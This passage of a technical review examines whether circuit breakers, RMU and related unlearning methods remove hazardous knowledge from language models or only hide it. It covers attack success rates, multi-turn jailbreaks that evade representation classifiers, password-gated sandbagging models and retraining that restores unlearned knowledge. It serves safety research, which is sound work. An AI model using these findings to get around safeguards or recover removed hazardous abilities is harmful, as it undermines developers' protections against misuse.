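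Removing a fact from a model is also less of an obstacle to a user who already has that fact. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026), a paper on diagnosing failures in models that handle both images and text, proposes a measurement that could help evaluators account for this. They record how often a model succeeds at a task unaided, and how often it succeeds when given the correct answers to the steps the task depends on. Suppose an edited model solves 10% of problems that require the boiling point of a harmless liquid, and 70% when the evaluator states the boiling point. The model lacks the fact or cannot reach it, but it has kept the skill of using it. An edit like this removes little of the hazard for users who can look the fact up and much more for users who cannot, which is another reason to specify the population of users.

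### Willingness and weights

Some hazards are dispositions. Hendrycks and Mazeika list power-seeking, dishonesty and hazardous goals among the things alignment should reduce. If a model acts on its own and nobody is trying to provoke it, changing what it tends to do may remove most of the danger. Zou and colleagues suggest that circuit breakers might one day help with power-seeking and dishonesty.

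Misuse is different, because the attacker is working to overcome the model's reluctance. Harmful output requires both capability and compliance, so an attacker who can restore compliance needs only a model that still has the capability. Zou and colleagues likewise object that refusal training leaves the harmful states accessible once someone gets past the refusal. They can hardly treat the disposition to comply as the hazard, since refusal training would then remove the hazard too, and they could no longer contrast their method with it on those grounds.

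The last candidate for the hazard is the weights themselves. No edit stops people who download a model from training it on the material the developer removed. If the hazard is that a model can be trained this way, every capable open-weight model has it, even one that never contained anything dangerous. Keeping the weights private only reduces exposure to the hazard, and that protection ends if someone steals them.

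But this standard is too high. Engineers call water-based paint inherently safer even though somebody could pour solvent into the tin, because that person would have to obtain the solvent and would be creating a new hazard. It makes more sense to treat later changes to the weights as one of the conditions under which an edit has to last. An edit is like the switch to water-based paint if restoring the ability takes as much data and effort as teaching it to a model that never had it. If a little training on unrelated text brings the ability back, the edit left the hazard in the model.

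For misuse, the best candidate for the hazard is the knowledge together with the ability to use it and to rebuild any missing parts. These remain when an engineer assumes that every safeguard has failed, including the model's tendency to refuse and any block on its access to the knowledge. On this definition, the ability is easy to accept as a hazard, but it is hard to show that an edit has removed it. Low attack success rates show only that the model rarely produced harmful output under the attacks that testers tried. They support the claim that the edit removes an "ability" only in a weaker sense, in which a model lacks the ability even if it still contains the knowledge but cannot access it.

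### Varshney's airship

Researchers applied inherently safe design to machine learning well before circuit breakers, but to address a different hazard. In *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning*, Varshney (2016) took four strategies from general safety engineering: inherently safe design, safety reserves, safe fail and procedural safeguards. Varshney's example of inherently safe design is an airship that does not use hydrogen, rather than one with equipment to keep its hydrogen from igniting.

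Varshney was concerned with the hazard of a model learning quirks of its training data. For example, a diagnostic model might learn that scans from one hospital usually show disease, because that hospital treats the sickest patients, and then fail everywhere else. Varshney proposed two ways to exclude the hazard. Developers could insist on models that people can interpret, so that someone can spot such a rule and remove it, or they could leave out any input that has no causal connection to the outcome. Either might reduce accuracy on standard tests.

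Varshney's scheme puts electrical fuses under safe fail, the strategy of keeping a system safe when it fails. Like a fuse, a household circuit breaker leaves the current available and cuts it off when something goes wrong, so by this scheme it is not an example of inherently safe design. The training method called circuit breakers is named after this device. The name doesn't determine what the method does, but it fits the description of interrupting harmful outputs better than that of removing a hazard.

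*On the Safety of Machine Learning* (Varshney and Alemzadeh, 2016) repeated the mapping and warned that interpreting a complex, opaque model after training and then repairing it "does not assure safety via inherently safe design", because the interpretation is not the rule the model uses to make its predictions. An analyst might find a simple explanation that matches most of a model's decisions and correct a fault in that explanation without changing how the model makes decisions.

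Taken literally, that reason does not apply to weight edits, because the weights are the rule the model uses, and a developer who changes them changes the rule. An edit has an advantage here over a filter or a written explanation, which don't change the weights.

But the developer still has to interpret the model to decide what to change. Zou and colleagues choose texts that they expect to produce the harmful representations, and they acknowledge that the quality of the result depends largely on how precisely the texts do so. Barez and colleagues add that nobody fully understands how individual weights relate to the higher-level patterns that emerge. A developer may therefore edit the real rule while mistaken about what it is. The developer faces the same difficulty after the edit, when establishing that the ability has gone from a model that nobody can interpret.

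An edit to an opaque model might remove a hazard completely, so the doubt is mainly about how anyone would know. Making the edit is not evidence that the hazard is gone. By contrast, someone who builds an airship without hydrogen knows that hazard is absent, because they know what went into the airship. The closest equivalent for a language model is to keep hazardous material out of the training data, although the model might still infer some of what was left out.

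## Redirecting harmful representations

Li and colleagues claim "higher inherent safety" for Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), a training method that pushes the model's representations of hazardous text towards a random direction. Zou and colleagues claim to remove "intrinsic" hazards with Representation Rerouting (RR), their main form of circuit breaker, which builds on RMU. In both methods, the developer keeps the original model unchanged for comparison and trains a copy to process harmful text differently and harmless text as before.

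### RMU and its random target

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and every layer produces a representation of every token. Li and colleagues choose one of the earlier layers. Before training starts they draw a random direction u, which then stays the same throughout, and pick a number c that sets how far along it the target lies. On hazardous text, training reduces the forget loss:

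L_forget = average over tokens of ‖r′ − c·u‖²

Here r′ is the edited model's representation of a token at the chosen layer, and the double bars with the square stand for squared distance. Every hazardous token has the same target, whatever the token means.

Real representations contain thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. Suppose the original model represents a hazardous sentence as (5, 0). With u = (0.6, 0.8) and c = 20, the target is (12, 16), and the squared distance to it is 7² + 16² = 305. Training changes the weights to reduce this distance. The target is four times as long as the original representation. The method uses a long target because Li and colleagues' experiments suggested that later layers have trouble processing very long representations from earlier ones.

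Training on the forget loss alone would severely damage the model, so RMU adds a retain loss, the squared distance between the edited and original models' representations of harmless text, and minimizes a weighted sum of the two losses. Training updates only the chosen layer and the two before it.

The hazardous biology text came from the research papers behind the WMDP questions, and the hazardous cybersecurity text came from passages on the code-sharing site GitHub. The harmless text came from a general encyclopedia. Li and colleagues had also collected harmless biology and computing texts, but RMU worked better without them, apparently because training on texts so close to the hazardous ones restored knowledge the model was meant to lose. But the edited models also lost some harmless knowledge, doing worse on introductory virology and computer security.

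RMU lowered the WMDP biology score of Zephyr-7B, an open-weight model with 7 billion weights, from 63.7% to 31.2%. After correcting for guessing, the share of questions the model could answer fell from about 52% to about 8%. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general academic knowledge, fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%. Three older unlearning methods left the biology score at 43.8% or higher and lowered the MMLU score by more than RMU did.

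### Representation Rerouting

Zou and colleagues found that the length of RMU's random target vector needs a lot of tuning, and when they tried RMU's loss for circuit breaking, training failed to converge. RR has no target, and its loss depends only on how much the new representation still resembles the old one.

The method uses two datasets. The circuit breaker set contains text that should trigger harmful processing. Zou and colleagues produced it by having an uncensored language model write harmful requests and answers, then discarding any that closely resembled HarmBench, their test benchmark. The retain set contains ordinary conversations and harmless requests that sound dangerous.

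Llama-3-8B-Instruct, one of the two main models in the study, had already learned to refuse, so a harmful request mostly produced the representations of a refusal. Zou and colleagues avoided this by removing the requests and keeping the harmful answers. They also added refusals to the retain set so that the edited model would keep refusing.

For text from the circuit breaker set, the loss uses the cosine between the original representation r and the edited one r′:

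cos(r, r′) = (r · r′) / (‖r‖ ‖r′‖)

The cosine is 1 when the two point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The rerouting loss is

L_s = ReLU(cos(r, r′))

where ReLU is a function that leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into 0.

Take the hazardous sentence that the original model represents as (5, 0). At the start of training the two models are identical, so the cosine is 1. Suppose that after some steps the edited model represents the sentence as (3, 4). The cosine is then

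(5 × 3 + 0 × 4) / (5 × 5) = 15/25 = 0.6

and so is the loss. More training turns the representation to (0, 5), where the cosine and the loss are both 0. If it went further, to (−3, 4), the cosine would be −0.6, but ReLU would keep the loss at 0. The training therefore has no reason to push past a right angle. It also has no reason to prefer (0, 5) to (0, 50), because the cosine ignores length. In practice, Zou and colleagues often saw the representations grow much longer, although nothing in the loss rewarded this.

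The retain loss L_r is the distance between r and r′ on text from the retain set. At step t of T, training minimises

L = c_s·L_s + c_r·L_r, with c_s = α(1 − t/2T) and c_r = α·t/2T

For Llama-3, α was 10, so during training the weight on rerouting harmful representations fell from 10 to 5, while the weight on retaining harmless ones rose from 0 to 5.

RR makes these changes through a low-rank adapter, a compact addition to the existing weights. If W is one of the model's tables of weights, the edited model uses

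W′ = W + BA

where A and B are much smaller tables. Training changes only A and B and leaves W as it was. A table with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns contains about 16.8 million numbers. If A has 16 rows and B has 16 columns, the adapter for that table contains about 131,000, or 0.8% as many. Zou and colleagues put adapters in every layer up to the twentieth and applied the rerouting loss at layers 10 and 20. Training took 150 steps, or about 20 minutes on one specialised chip. A developer can afterwards add BA into W and distribute a single table, so the edited model runs as fast as the original.

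### What circuit breakers achieved in 2024

Zou and colleagues tested the models on HarmBench requests without an attack and under each of nine attacks. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the average attack success rate fell from 38.1% to 3.8%, while the score on MT-Bench, which rates conversation out of 10, went from 8.05 to 8.00. On Mistral-7B, the average attack success rate fell from 76.7% to 9.8%, and the MT-Bench score went from 7.60 to 7.53. An adversarially trained Mistral model did worse on both measures, with an average attack success rate of 31.7% and an MT-Bench score of 6.00.

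The averages cover attacks with different success rates. The most successful attack on the edited Mistral model worked 23.3% of the time, and the most successful on the edited Llama-3 worked 9.6% of the time. Zou and colleagues used none of the attacks in RR training, but they did use some attack examples from HarmBench's validation set to choose its settings.

They also tried RR on a model that can call software functions, such as one that sends an email. When testers forced the model to begin its response with a function call, RR reduced its compliance with harmful requests from 82% to 14%.

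Redirecting harmful representations seemed to affect ordinary users only slightly. Zou and colleagues took 500 harmless requests from real conversations and counted refusals, including answers that broke down into improbable text. The refusal rate rose from 2.2% to 6.2% for Llama-3 and from 2.0% to 3.4% for Mistral. For comparison, Claude 3 Opus, a leading closed model at the time, refused 20.6%.

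### Evaluations in 2025 and 2026

In most later evaluations, circuit breakers lowered attack success, but the size of the reduction and the drawbacks varied. Many of these evaluations come from researchers promoting their own methods, so they have to be read with that in mind.

Yousefpour, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Bending for Large Language Model Safety*, introduced a successor that they describe as improving "(potentially inherent) safety". Its loss has four terms:

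L = ½‖v_s‖ − α‖v_u‖ − β·cos(A_u) + γ·KL

Here v_s is the change the edit makes to the representation of a safe text, and v_u is the change for an unsafe one. The first term keeps safe representations where they were. The second rewards moving unsafe ones as far as possible, whereas RR stops once they are at a right angle to the originals. The third rewards similarity among the representations of unsafe requests, so that the model refuses consistently instead of producing random text. The last keeps the model's word-by-word predictions on safe text close to those of the original model.

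Across eight attack tests, the average attack success rate against the unedited models was 34.0% for Llama-3 and 60.6% for Mistral. The table gives the rates after editing. It also includes results from *AnchorRep* (Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues, 2026), which tried attacks developed on other models and counted how often a model responded to a harmless request with gibberish.

| Measure (lower is better) | Model | RMU | Circuit breakers | Representation Bending |
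|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attack success, Yousefpour and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | 10.8% | 8.0% | 3.1% |
| | Mistral-7B | 16.2% | 11.7% | 3.2% |
| Success of attacks from other models, Wertheizer and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | 1.0% | 0% | 1.0% |
| | Mistral-7B | 33.9% | 1.0% | 1.9% |
| Harmless requests answered with gibberish, Wertheizer and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | 0.1% | 77.1% | 0.1% |
| | Mistral-7B | 0.4% | 22.1% | 10.0% |

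The 77.1% is startling because the method had seemed to do almost no harm to the model's performance. The requests came from OR-Bench, a benchmark of harmless requests that models tend to refuse because they sound harmful. The figure therefore does not mean that the model was useless for everyday questions, and its MT-Bench score fell by only 0.18, but the earlier tests had missed a serious fault. Wertheizer and colleagues found that the measured refusal rate on the OR-Bench requests fell by 48.6 percentage points, presumably because gibberish does not count as a refusal. A tester who looked only at refusals would have concluded that circuit breakers had made the model more helpful.

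Yousefpour and colleagues found a similar problem, but also evidence that it can be avoided. Zou and colleagues' published circuit-breaker version of Llama-3 complied with only 52.4% of harmless but suspiciously worded requests, compared with 92.0% for the original model. When Yousefpour and colleagues trained circuit breakers on different data, the model complied with 89.2% of these requests, and attacks succeeded only slightly more often than against the published version. Training data seems to matter as much here as the loss function.

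*From Detection to Refusal* (2026) reports a small test on 100 attack prompts in which circuit breakers lowered Llama-3's rate of safe responses from 84% to 65%. This is hard to reconcile with the other results, but the test may have used a different method. The paper describes circuit breakers as mapping inputs to a predefined refusal direction, which RR does not do.

*LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used RR for unlearning, with hazardous biology and cybersecurity texts in place of harmful conversations. On WMDP biology, Llama-3's score fell from 71.0% to 29.2% with RR and to 27.8% with RMU. Mistral's fell from 67.5% to 28.0% with RR and to 30.9% with RMU. By this measure, the two methods perform similarly when given the same data.

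The side effects were inconsistent across models. After RR on cybersecurity texts, Llama-3 did nearly as well as before on school mathematics problems, but Mistral's score on them fell from 50.2% to 3.7%. Llama-3 scored 22.7% on MMLU's computer security questions, which is no better than guessing.

One successor to RMU is Adaptive RMU, described in *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025), which makes the length of the random target proportional to that of the original representation. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) argues that existing representation-level methods disturb a model's activity without regard to which features encode the hazardous knowledge, and proposes a more selective method. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) still used RMU and Adaptive RMU as its main baselines.

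Attackers who study an edited model and adapt to it still get past representation-level defences some of the time, including Wertheizer and colleagues' own.

### Interlock or change of design?

An interlock is a safeguard that stops a machine when it detects an unsafe condition. A microwave oven's interlock, for example, cuts the power when somebody opens the door. RR could be an interlock that training has built into the model, so that the model detects when it is in a harmful state and diverts its processing. Or it could be a permanent change of design, since there is no separate detector to fail and the edited model computes differently from the original.

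Zou and colleagues' account often fits the first reading. They wanted the circuit breakers to work once an attacker had got past the model's refusals, which makes RR a second line of defence. They also describe prompts that trigger the circuit breakers, and they could observe when this happened. In one test, they supplied the opening words of a harmful answer and compared the edited model's representations with the original's. From layer 10 onwards, the cosine similarity between the two changed sharply while the model was still processing those words. With another prompt, the change came only after the model had begun to write.

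For comparison, Zou and colleagues built what is clearly an interlock: a small classifier, trained on the same two datasets, that checks the representation of every token and halts the answer if one looks harmful. They set its threshold so that it refused about as many ordinary requests as RR did. Across five settings, the better of two classifiers reduced average attack success on Llama-3 from 32.6% to 6.8%, compared with 3.1% for RR. On Mistral, it reduced attack success from 80.6% to 14.3%, compared with 11.2% for RR. The test favors the classifier, because the attackers did not know it was there. Even so, an explicit detector achieved most of RR's reduction in attack success, and Zou and colleagues count both methods as circuit breaking.

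The case for the second reading comes from the arithmetic. When a representation h reaches a layer with an adapter, the layer computes

W′h = Wh + BAh

The edited model does the same calculation for every text, with no threshold and no step that checks for harm and branches. The term BAh has a large effect on harmful text but little overall effect on harmless text. A reduces h to a few numbers that show how far h points in certain directions, and B turns those numbers into a correction. Someone could therefore call A a sensor and B a valve, but every pair of successive weight tables works roughly like this, including the ones a model uses to write recipes. We can tell from the arithmetic that RR has no separate detector, but not whether the hazard has gone.

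#### Is the hazard absent?

If the safeguard fails completely and BA disappears, W remains, which is the original model with all its abilities. But this is a slightly unfair test of RR, because removing any adapter restores the original weights, even if the adapter had erased something. A low-rank adapter can erase information. In two dimensions, for example, it can cancel the first number of every representation, destroying the information stored there. Once the developer has merged that adapter into W, nobody who has only the merged weights can recover the number.

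RR's loss does not require erasure. Suppose the edited model rotated every harmful representation by 90 degrees, so that (5, 0) became (0, 5) and (3, 4) became (−4, 3). The cosine between each original representation and its rotated version would be 0, and so would the rerouting loss. But no information would be lost, because rotating the representations back would recover them exactly. The later layers would probably produce nonsense, because they learned to work with the original directions. A developer who saw a loss of 0 and a nonsensical answer could not tell this case from real erasure.

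RMU's forget loss is stricter. If it reached 0, every hazardous token would have the same representation at the chosen layer, and nothing there would distinguish a question about one virus from a question about another. But training does not reach 0, and RMU changes only three layers. Later layers may still store the relevant facts, but they no longer receive a usable representation of the question.

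Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, report a case where the ability clearly survived, and conclude that it was "gated, not destroyed". They applied RR to test models that hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password. With the password, accuracy stayed within four percentage points of the original model's. When they removed the adapter, the models went back to their earlier state.

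This shows that RR can block an ability without destroying it, but not that it always does. Le and colleagues rerouted only the representations that arise without the password, deliberately leaving the ability accessible with it. A developer who wanted to block all access would train differently but with the same loss, which would still be satisfied by making the representations orthogonal to the originals.

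#### Does anything have to act on demand?

An interlock by definition has to act on demand, so RR fails this test on the first reading. RR does better on the second reading, since it needs no outside signal or operator and works whenever the model runs. But the diversion still has to happen each time harmful text comes up. Le and colleagues found that rerouting happens anew on every forward pass, the calculations that produce the next token.

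Like a detector, RR can also miss a harmful answer or divert a harmless one. The gibberish that Wertheizer and colleagues recorded looks very much like a false alarm. Neither error can occur with water-based paint, because there is no flammable solvent to respond to. False alarms don't prove that RR is a safeguard, since actually deleting harmful knowledge could also remove harmless knowledge, but they do show that RR's effect depends on how the model represents each new text.

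RR is probably more like a tank's overflow pipe than the switch in a microwave oven. The pipe is a permanent part of the tank and diverts any liquid that reaches its height, with no sensor and no need for anyone to turn it on. But the tank still contains the liquid, and the pipe works only if it is in the right place and wide enough. Process engineers would call it a passive protective layer, and on present evidence RR belongs in the same class. Both readings are partly right, because RR is a lasting change to the design, meant to divert something that may still be in the model.

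RMU is harder to classify because it targets the hazardous knowledge itself. If it removes that knowledge, nothing needs to act on demand, and RMU passes both tests for the hazards it covers. But some of the knowledge returns after further training, which suggests that it is still in the weights. If so, RMU is also a protective layer.

### Covering outputs instead of attacks

When circuit breakers are compared to ordinary safeguards, their defenders can reply that RR does not require anyone to foresee each attack. Zou and colleagues say they need to cover only "a well defined set" of harmful outputs, because every successful attack has to end in one.

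They add that an answer takes many steps, and the attacker has to keep control of all of them. If each of 100 steps had an independent 5% chance of interruption, fewer than 1 in 100 harmful answers would be completed.

The 2024 results support this reply, but the reply doesn't distinguish RR from a protective layer. A high-level switch on a tank also shuts the feed valve whether the level is rising because of a faulty pump, a distracted operator or a saboteur. Responding to the outcome rather than the cause makes a safeguard more reliable, but it doesn't reduce the amount of material in the tank.

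The reply also depends on somebody being able to define the set of outputs and find text that represents it. Zou and colleagues tested this by training separate models on six categories of harm. Each model resisted attacks well in its own category, but its protection in other categories depended largely on how close they were to its training data. Training on a broad category such as illegal activities carried over better than training on cybercrime.

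Zhu and colleagues compared ways of collecting hazardous text for unlearning and found that the results depended even more strongly on the data. RMU brought Llama-3's biology score down to 27.8% when it used the expert collection of biosecurity text, but left it at 71.2% when it used key biosecurity facts that a language model had listed from a keyword.

Zou and colleagues also assume that the representation of a harmful answer is "independent of any attack capable of eliciting it". Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025) give reason to doubt this in *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*. They trained a classifier to tell harmful representations from benign ones in single exchanges, with more than 99% accuracy. Then they took harmful answers from longer conversations and kept the wording the same while varying how much of the preceding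 conversation the model received. As the model received more of it, the classifier generally labelled fewer of the answers harmful.

Bullwinkel and colleagues examined only five such conversations in depth, and Zou and colleagues had limited their claim to single exchanges. But the result bears directly on the reply's central point. If the representation of an answer depends on what came before it, covering the answer in one context does not cover it in all of them, and the defender again has to consider how an attacker might reach it. The result also weakens the argument from many steps, because a conversation that makes one step look benign may do the same for the next, so the chances of interruption at each step are not independent.

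The reply also doesn't address outputs outside the developer's set. A missing output matters less if the model has lost the hazardous ability, because the model then has nothing dangerous to put in the answer. But if RR has only diverted the outputs in the set, an attacker who finds a missing one can use all of the original model's abilities.

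## Whether edited models have lost the knowledge or only hide it

A model can give the same wrong answer whether an edit removed a fact from its weights or only hid it. After RMU, Zephyr-7B scored 31.2% on WMDP biology, not far above guessing, which fits either explanation. The difference matters for the tests of permanence and inseparability, because anyone who undoes the hiding recovers the knowledge without having to teach it to the model again, as they would if it had been removed.

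The designer's intention doesn't settle whether a model has lost knowledge or only hides it. In *SoK*, Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025) sort unlearning methods into those meant to remove knowledge and those that let the model keep it but restrict its output. They put RMU in the second group, although Li and colleagues had claimed "higher inherent safety" for unlearned models. The first group includes gradient ascent, which reverses ordinary training so that the model gets worse at predicting the unwanted text, and negative preference optimization (NPO), a gentler version of it.

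*Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) counts gradient ascent and NPO as suppression, because the edited models don't behave like models trained without the unwanted data. It measures how far an edited model's predictions are from those of a model retrained without that data. On one benchmark the distance was 0.7 to 1.2 for gradient ascent and NPO, and about 0.1 for methods that try to match the retrained model's predictions. Test scores far below chance, which is 25% on four-option questions, also suggest suppression, because the model is probably avoiding the right answers and must retain some knowledge of them to do so.

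### Two models that behave alike

An edited model may still have the capability even if its outputs are exactly right. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, using small models and Korean as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They trained one 100-million-weight model on English and Korean, and another of the same design on English alone. Then they trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only model's outputs on texts in both languages, until the two behaved almost identically.

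When they trained both models on Korean, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster. A third model, which they had trained from random weights to imitate the English-only model, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model did. The pattern was the same in arithmetic, where the skills to remove were multiplication and division.

This experiment has a good baseline, a model that never learned Korean. Developers of large models seldom have such a baseline, because making one means repeating the pretraining. Without it, fast relearning is hard to interpret. If a developer trains an edited model on virology and it then answers virology questions, the training may have taught it virology rather than restored hidden knowledge.

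### Deeb and Roger's recovery test

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, found a way round this objection that needs no twin. They start with a strict definition of removal. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If it had been founded in 1949, the training texts would have said so, and the original weights would be slightly different. An unlearning method has removed the date if the edited weights would have come out the same either way, apart from random variation. In symbols,

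I(U(θ), Y) = 0

where θ is the original weights, U is the unlearning method, Y is the answer to the question and I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another.

Nobody can calculate this for a real language model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it with an experiment:

1. They collect facts that the model knows and that are no help in guessing one another. One set consists of twentieth-century events and their years. The year in which Juan Carlos I became King of Spain gives no clue to the year in which Pac-Man came out.
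2. They apply an unlearning method to all the facts.
3. They divide the facts at random into five groups of 157 and retrain the edited model on four of them, 628 facts in all.
4. They test it on the fifth group, which the retraining left out.

Memorising 628 dates does not teach a model other dates. If retraining sharply raises the model's accuracy on the fifth group, those answers must already have been in the weights, and the retraining has undone whatever kept the model from using them.

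The argument fails if the facts used for retraining help the model answer questions about the held-out facts, so Deeb and Roger tested for this. They invented people with random years of birth and split them into five groups. They then took a model that had never seen any of these people and retrained it on four of the groups. It scored at most 31.2% on the fifth, compared with 25% for guessing. They also cut the 3,260 WMDP questions on biology and cybersecurity to 785, because many of the originals drew on the same information.

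Most experiments used Llama 3 with 8 billion weights and three unlearning methods: RMU, gradient ascent combined with ordinary training on material to keep, and training on wrong answers. The main results include only edits after which the model lost at most 5% of its accuracy on the material it was meant to keep. For knowledge from pretraining, all three methods had recovery rates of at least 88%. Deeb and Roger also retrained the RMU version of Zephyr-7B that Li and colleagues published, and it regained most of its lost accuracy.

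When Deeb and Roger applied RMU so strongly that accuracy on the material to keep fell to 25%, retraining still brought back most of the years. So the need to preserve the rest of the model probably doesn't explain why the methods left the knowledge recoverable.

### Reading an 88% recovery rate

The recovery rate compares the edited model with the original after both have had the same retraining:

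recovery rate = (edited model's accuracy on the fifth group) / (original model's accuracy on the fifth group)

The original model needs the same retraining, because practice with the question format can change any model's score. Suppose the original scores 65% after retraining, and the edited model goes from 30% to 57.2%. The rate is then 57.2/65, or 88%.

A rate of 0% is practically out of reach on multiple-choice questions, because blind guessing would here count as a recovery rate of 38%. Correcting both scores for guessing gives

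(57.2 − 25) / (65 − 25) = 32.2/40 = 80.5%

After correcting for guessing, an 88% rate means roughly four-fifths of the knowledge came back. The correction matters most for low rates, where guessing accounts for much of the score.

High recovery is strong evidence that an edit hid the knowledge, but low recovery is weaker evidence that an edit removed it, because a method might hide each fact in a different part of the model, where uncovering some facts wouldn't uncover the others. Deeb and Roger tried to build a difficult case of this kind. They taught a model random birthdays using only the first half of its layers, then made it unlearn some of them using only the second half, so the knowledge stayed in the first half. The model also had to keep answering questions about other people's birthdays. Accuracy on the unlearned birthdays fell from 98% to 35%, and retraining brought it back to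 83%. The test worked in this case, though hiding that nobody deliberately created may look different.

Results also depend on how the model learned the facts. When it had learned the random birthdays through ordinary fine-tuning, the recovery rate was below 35% for two of the three methods. Deeb and Roger had reported high recovery here in an earlier version, but the result changed after a reviewer's question led them to find and fix names that appeared twice with different birthdays. They suspect that fine-tuning stores facts less deeply than pretraining does. If so, evaluations that teach a model invented facts and then remove them overstate how durable unlearning is for knowledge learned in pretraining, such as virology.

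The method also works only for facts. A tester cannot, for example, divide programming skill into independent pieces and withhold a fifth of them. Deeb and Roger's result therefore covers the knowledge part of the hazard but not the ability to use or rebuild that knowledge.

### Why edits reverse

Later research has looked inside edited models for the reason. Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Erase or Hide?*, measured how much each neuron contributes to a particular answer:

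A = h × ∂P/∂h

Here h is the neuron's activity, P is the probability the model assigns to the answer, and ∂P/∂h is how fast that probability changes as h changes. The neuron pushes the model towards the answer when A is positive and away from it when A is negative.

Suppose a neuron contributes +6 to an answer. An edit could remove the knowledge by reducing this to 0, or hide it by leaving the +6 alone and training another neuron to contribute −6. The total is 0 either way, so the model stops giving the answer. But if later training weakens the second neuron to −1, the total rises to +5 and the answer returns. Yang and colleagues call neurons like the second one "spurious unlearning neurons". They found that the usual unlearning methods increased negative contributions more than they reduced positive ones.

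Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, studied directions in the model's representations instead of single neurons. They ranked these directions by how much Llama-3.1-8B's representations of the texts to be unlearned vary along them. A few directions, called dominant components, account for most of the variation, and many minor components account for the rest. Dominant components tend to be shared by many texts, while minor ones carry more of what is specific to each text.

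Unlearning mostly changed the dominant components, and retraining often reversed more than 90% of that change. Xiao and colleagues derive an approximate formula for the share of the change that retraining reverses along component k:

recovery ≈ 1 − exp(−c·σ²·T)

where σ² is the variation along that component, T is the number of retraining steps and c is a constant. If c·σ²·T is 3 for a dominant component, retraining reverses 95% of the change. For a component with a hundredth of the variation the exponent is 0.03, and the same retraining reverses only 3%.

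This would explain why Deeb and Roger's test works. An edit that moves representations along directions shared by all the facts blocks them together, so retraining on four-fifths of them also restores the rest. The formula simplifies by treating the model as roughly linear. It implies that a hundred times as many steps would reverse the change along the minor component too, although Xiao and colleagues argue separately that the corrections from different examples would largely cancel out along that component.

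### Methods that claim more durable erasure

If edits fail because they change the wrong components, a developer can try changing the others. Xiao and colleagues remove the dominant components from the representations before calculating the unlearning loss, so that training has to act on the minor ones. They combine this method, Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), with existing ones, including MLP Breaking and CIR. MLP Breaking makes the outputs of some of the model's internal blocks perpendicular to the original outputs, much as RR does with representations. CIR filters dominant components out of the weight updates. The table gives accuracy on the held-out facts before and after retraining, in an experiment modelled on Deeb and Roger's.

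| Version of Llama-3.1-8B | WMDP cybersecurity | WMDP biology | Years of events | General knowledge (MMLU) after the cybersecurity edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 57.6% | 64.0% | 68.4% | 65.1% |
| RMU | 28.7% → 54.6% | 26.7% → 49.8% | 33.0% → 64.3% | 52.8% |
| RMU with MCU | 28.8% → 53.9% | 28.0% → 48.7% | 30.8% → 54.9% | 49.3% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR | 20.2% → 37.2% | 22.1% → 29.7% | 32.7% → 39.4% | 65.0% |
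| MLP Breaking with CIR and MCU | 25.9% → 31.6% | 22.8% → 26.4% | 25.9% → 30.9% | 64.7% |

Retraining brought back about 91% of the cybersecurity knowledge after RMU and about 20% after the best combination, measured against the original model's score before any retraining and corrected for guessing. For biology, only about 4% came back after the best combination. These results are much better than Deeb and Roger's main results for knowledge from pretraining, and the model lost almost no general knowledge. MCU accounts for only part of the improvement, because it did little for RMU by itself and MLP Breaking and CIR had already produced most of the gain. Xiao and colleagues tested mainly against retraining and warn developers not to treat robust unlearning as a complete guarantee.

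Based on their diagnosis, Yang and colleagues designed SSIUU, which penalises any growth in negative contributions during unlearning, so that training has to reduce the positive ones. They tested it against other methods on facts about celebrities, using a version of Llama with 3 billion weights. Every method reduced accuracy on the target facts to 0%. After retraining on a tenth of those facts, accuracy on the rest rose to 68.4% for gradient ascent, 52.6% for RMU and 14.8% for SSIUU. NPO, which has no such penalty, did nearly as well as SSIUU, at 18.3%.

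Yang and colleagues also retrained the models on 1,000 ordinary instructions unrelated to the celebrities. Accuracy rose to between 13% and 33% for the edited Llama models, and to 63.6% for one edited Qwen model. Because accuracy started at 0%, any change in how a model guesses can only raise it, so the smaller figures may partly reflect luck. But the larger ones suggest that ordinary retraining can unintentionally reverse an edit.

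Lee and colleagues took a more drastic approach, based on the third model in their Korean experiment. If a developer unlearns a capability and then trains a model with random weights to imitate the result, the new model learns the wanted behaviour and has no old weights in which the unwanted capability could survive. Since this costs nearly as much as training from scratch, they also tried damaging the weights only partly:

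new weight = (1 − α) × old weight + α × β × noise

The UNDO method damages a copy of an unlearned model by shrinking its weights and adding random noise. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, for example, a weight of 0.5 becomes 0.2 plus a little noise. The developer then repairs the copy by training it to imitate the original unlearned model. Higher values of α slow relearning but increase the compute needed for the repair. At the strongest setting, UNDO was as robust as retraining on perfectly filtered data and used 60–80% of the compute.

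That result comes from small models that Lee and colleagues trained themselves. On WMDP, with a model of 2 billion weights, UNDO made relearning harder but lowered the MMLU score by nearly 5 percentage points on average. Other methods offered similar trade-offs. Lee and colleagues attribute UNDO's trade-off to too little repair training, which used only 0.015% as much data as the original pretraining.

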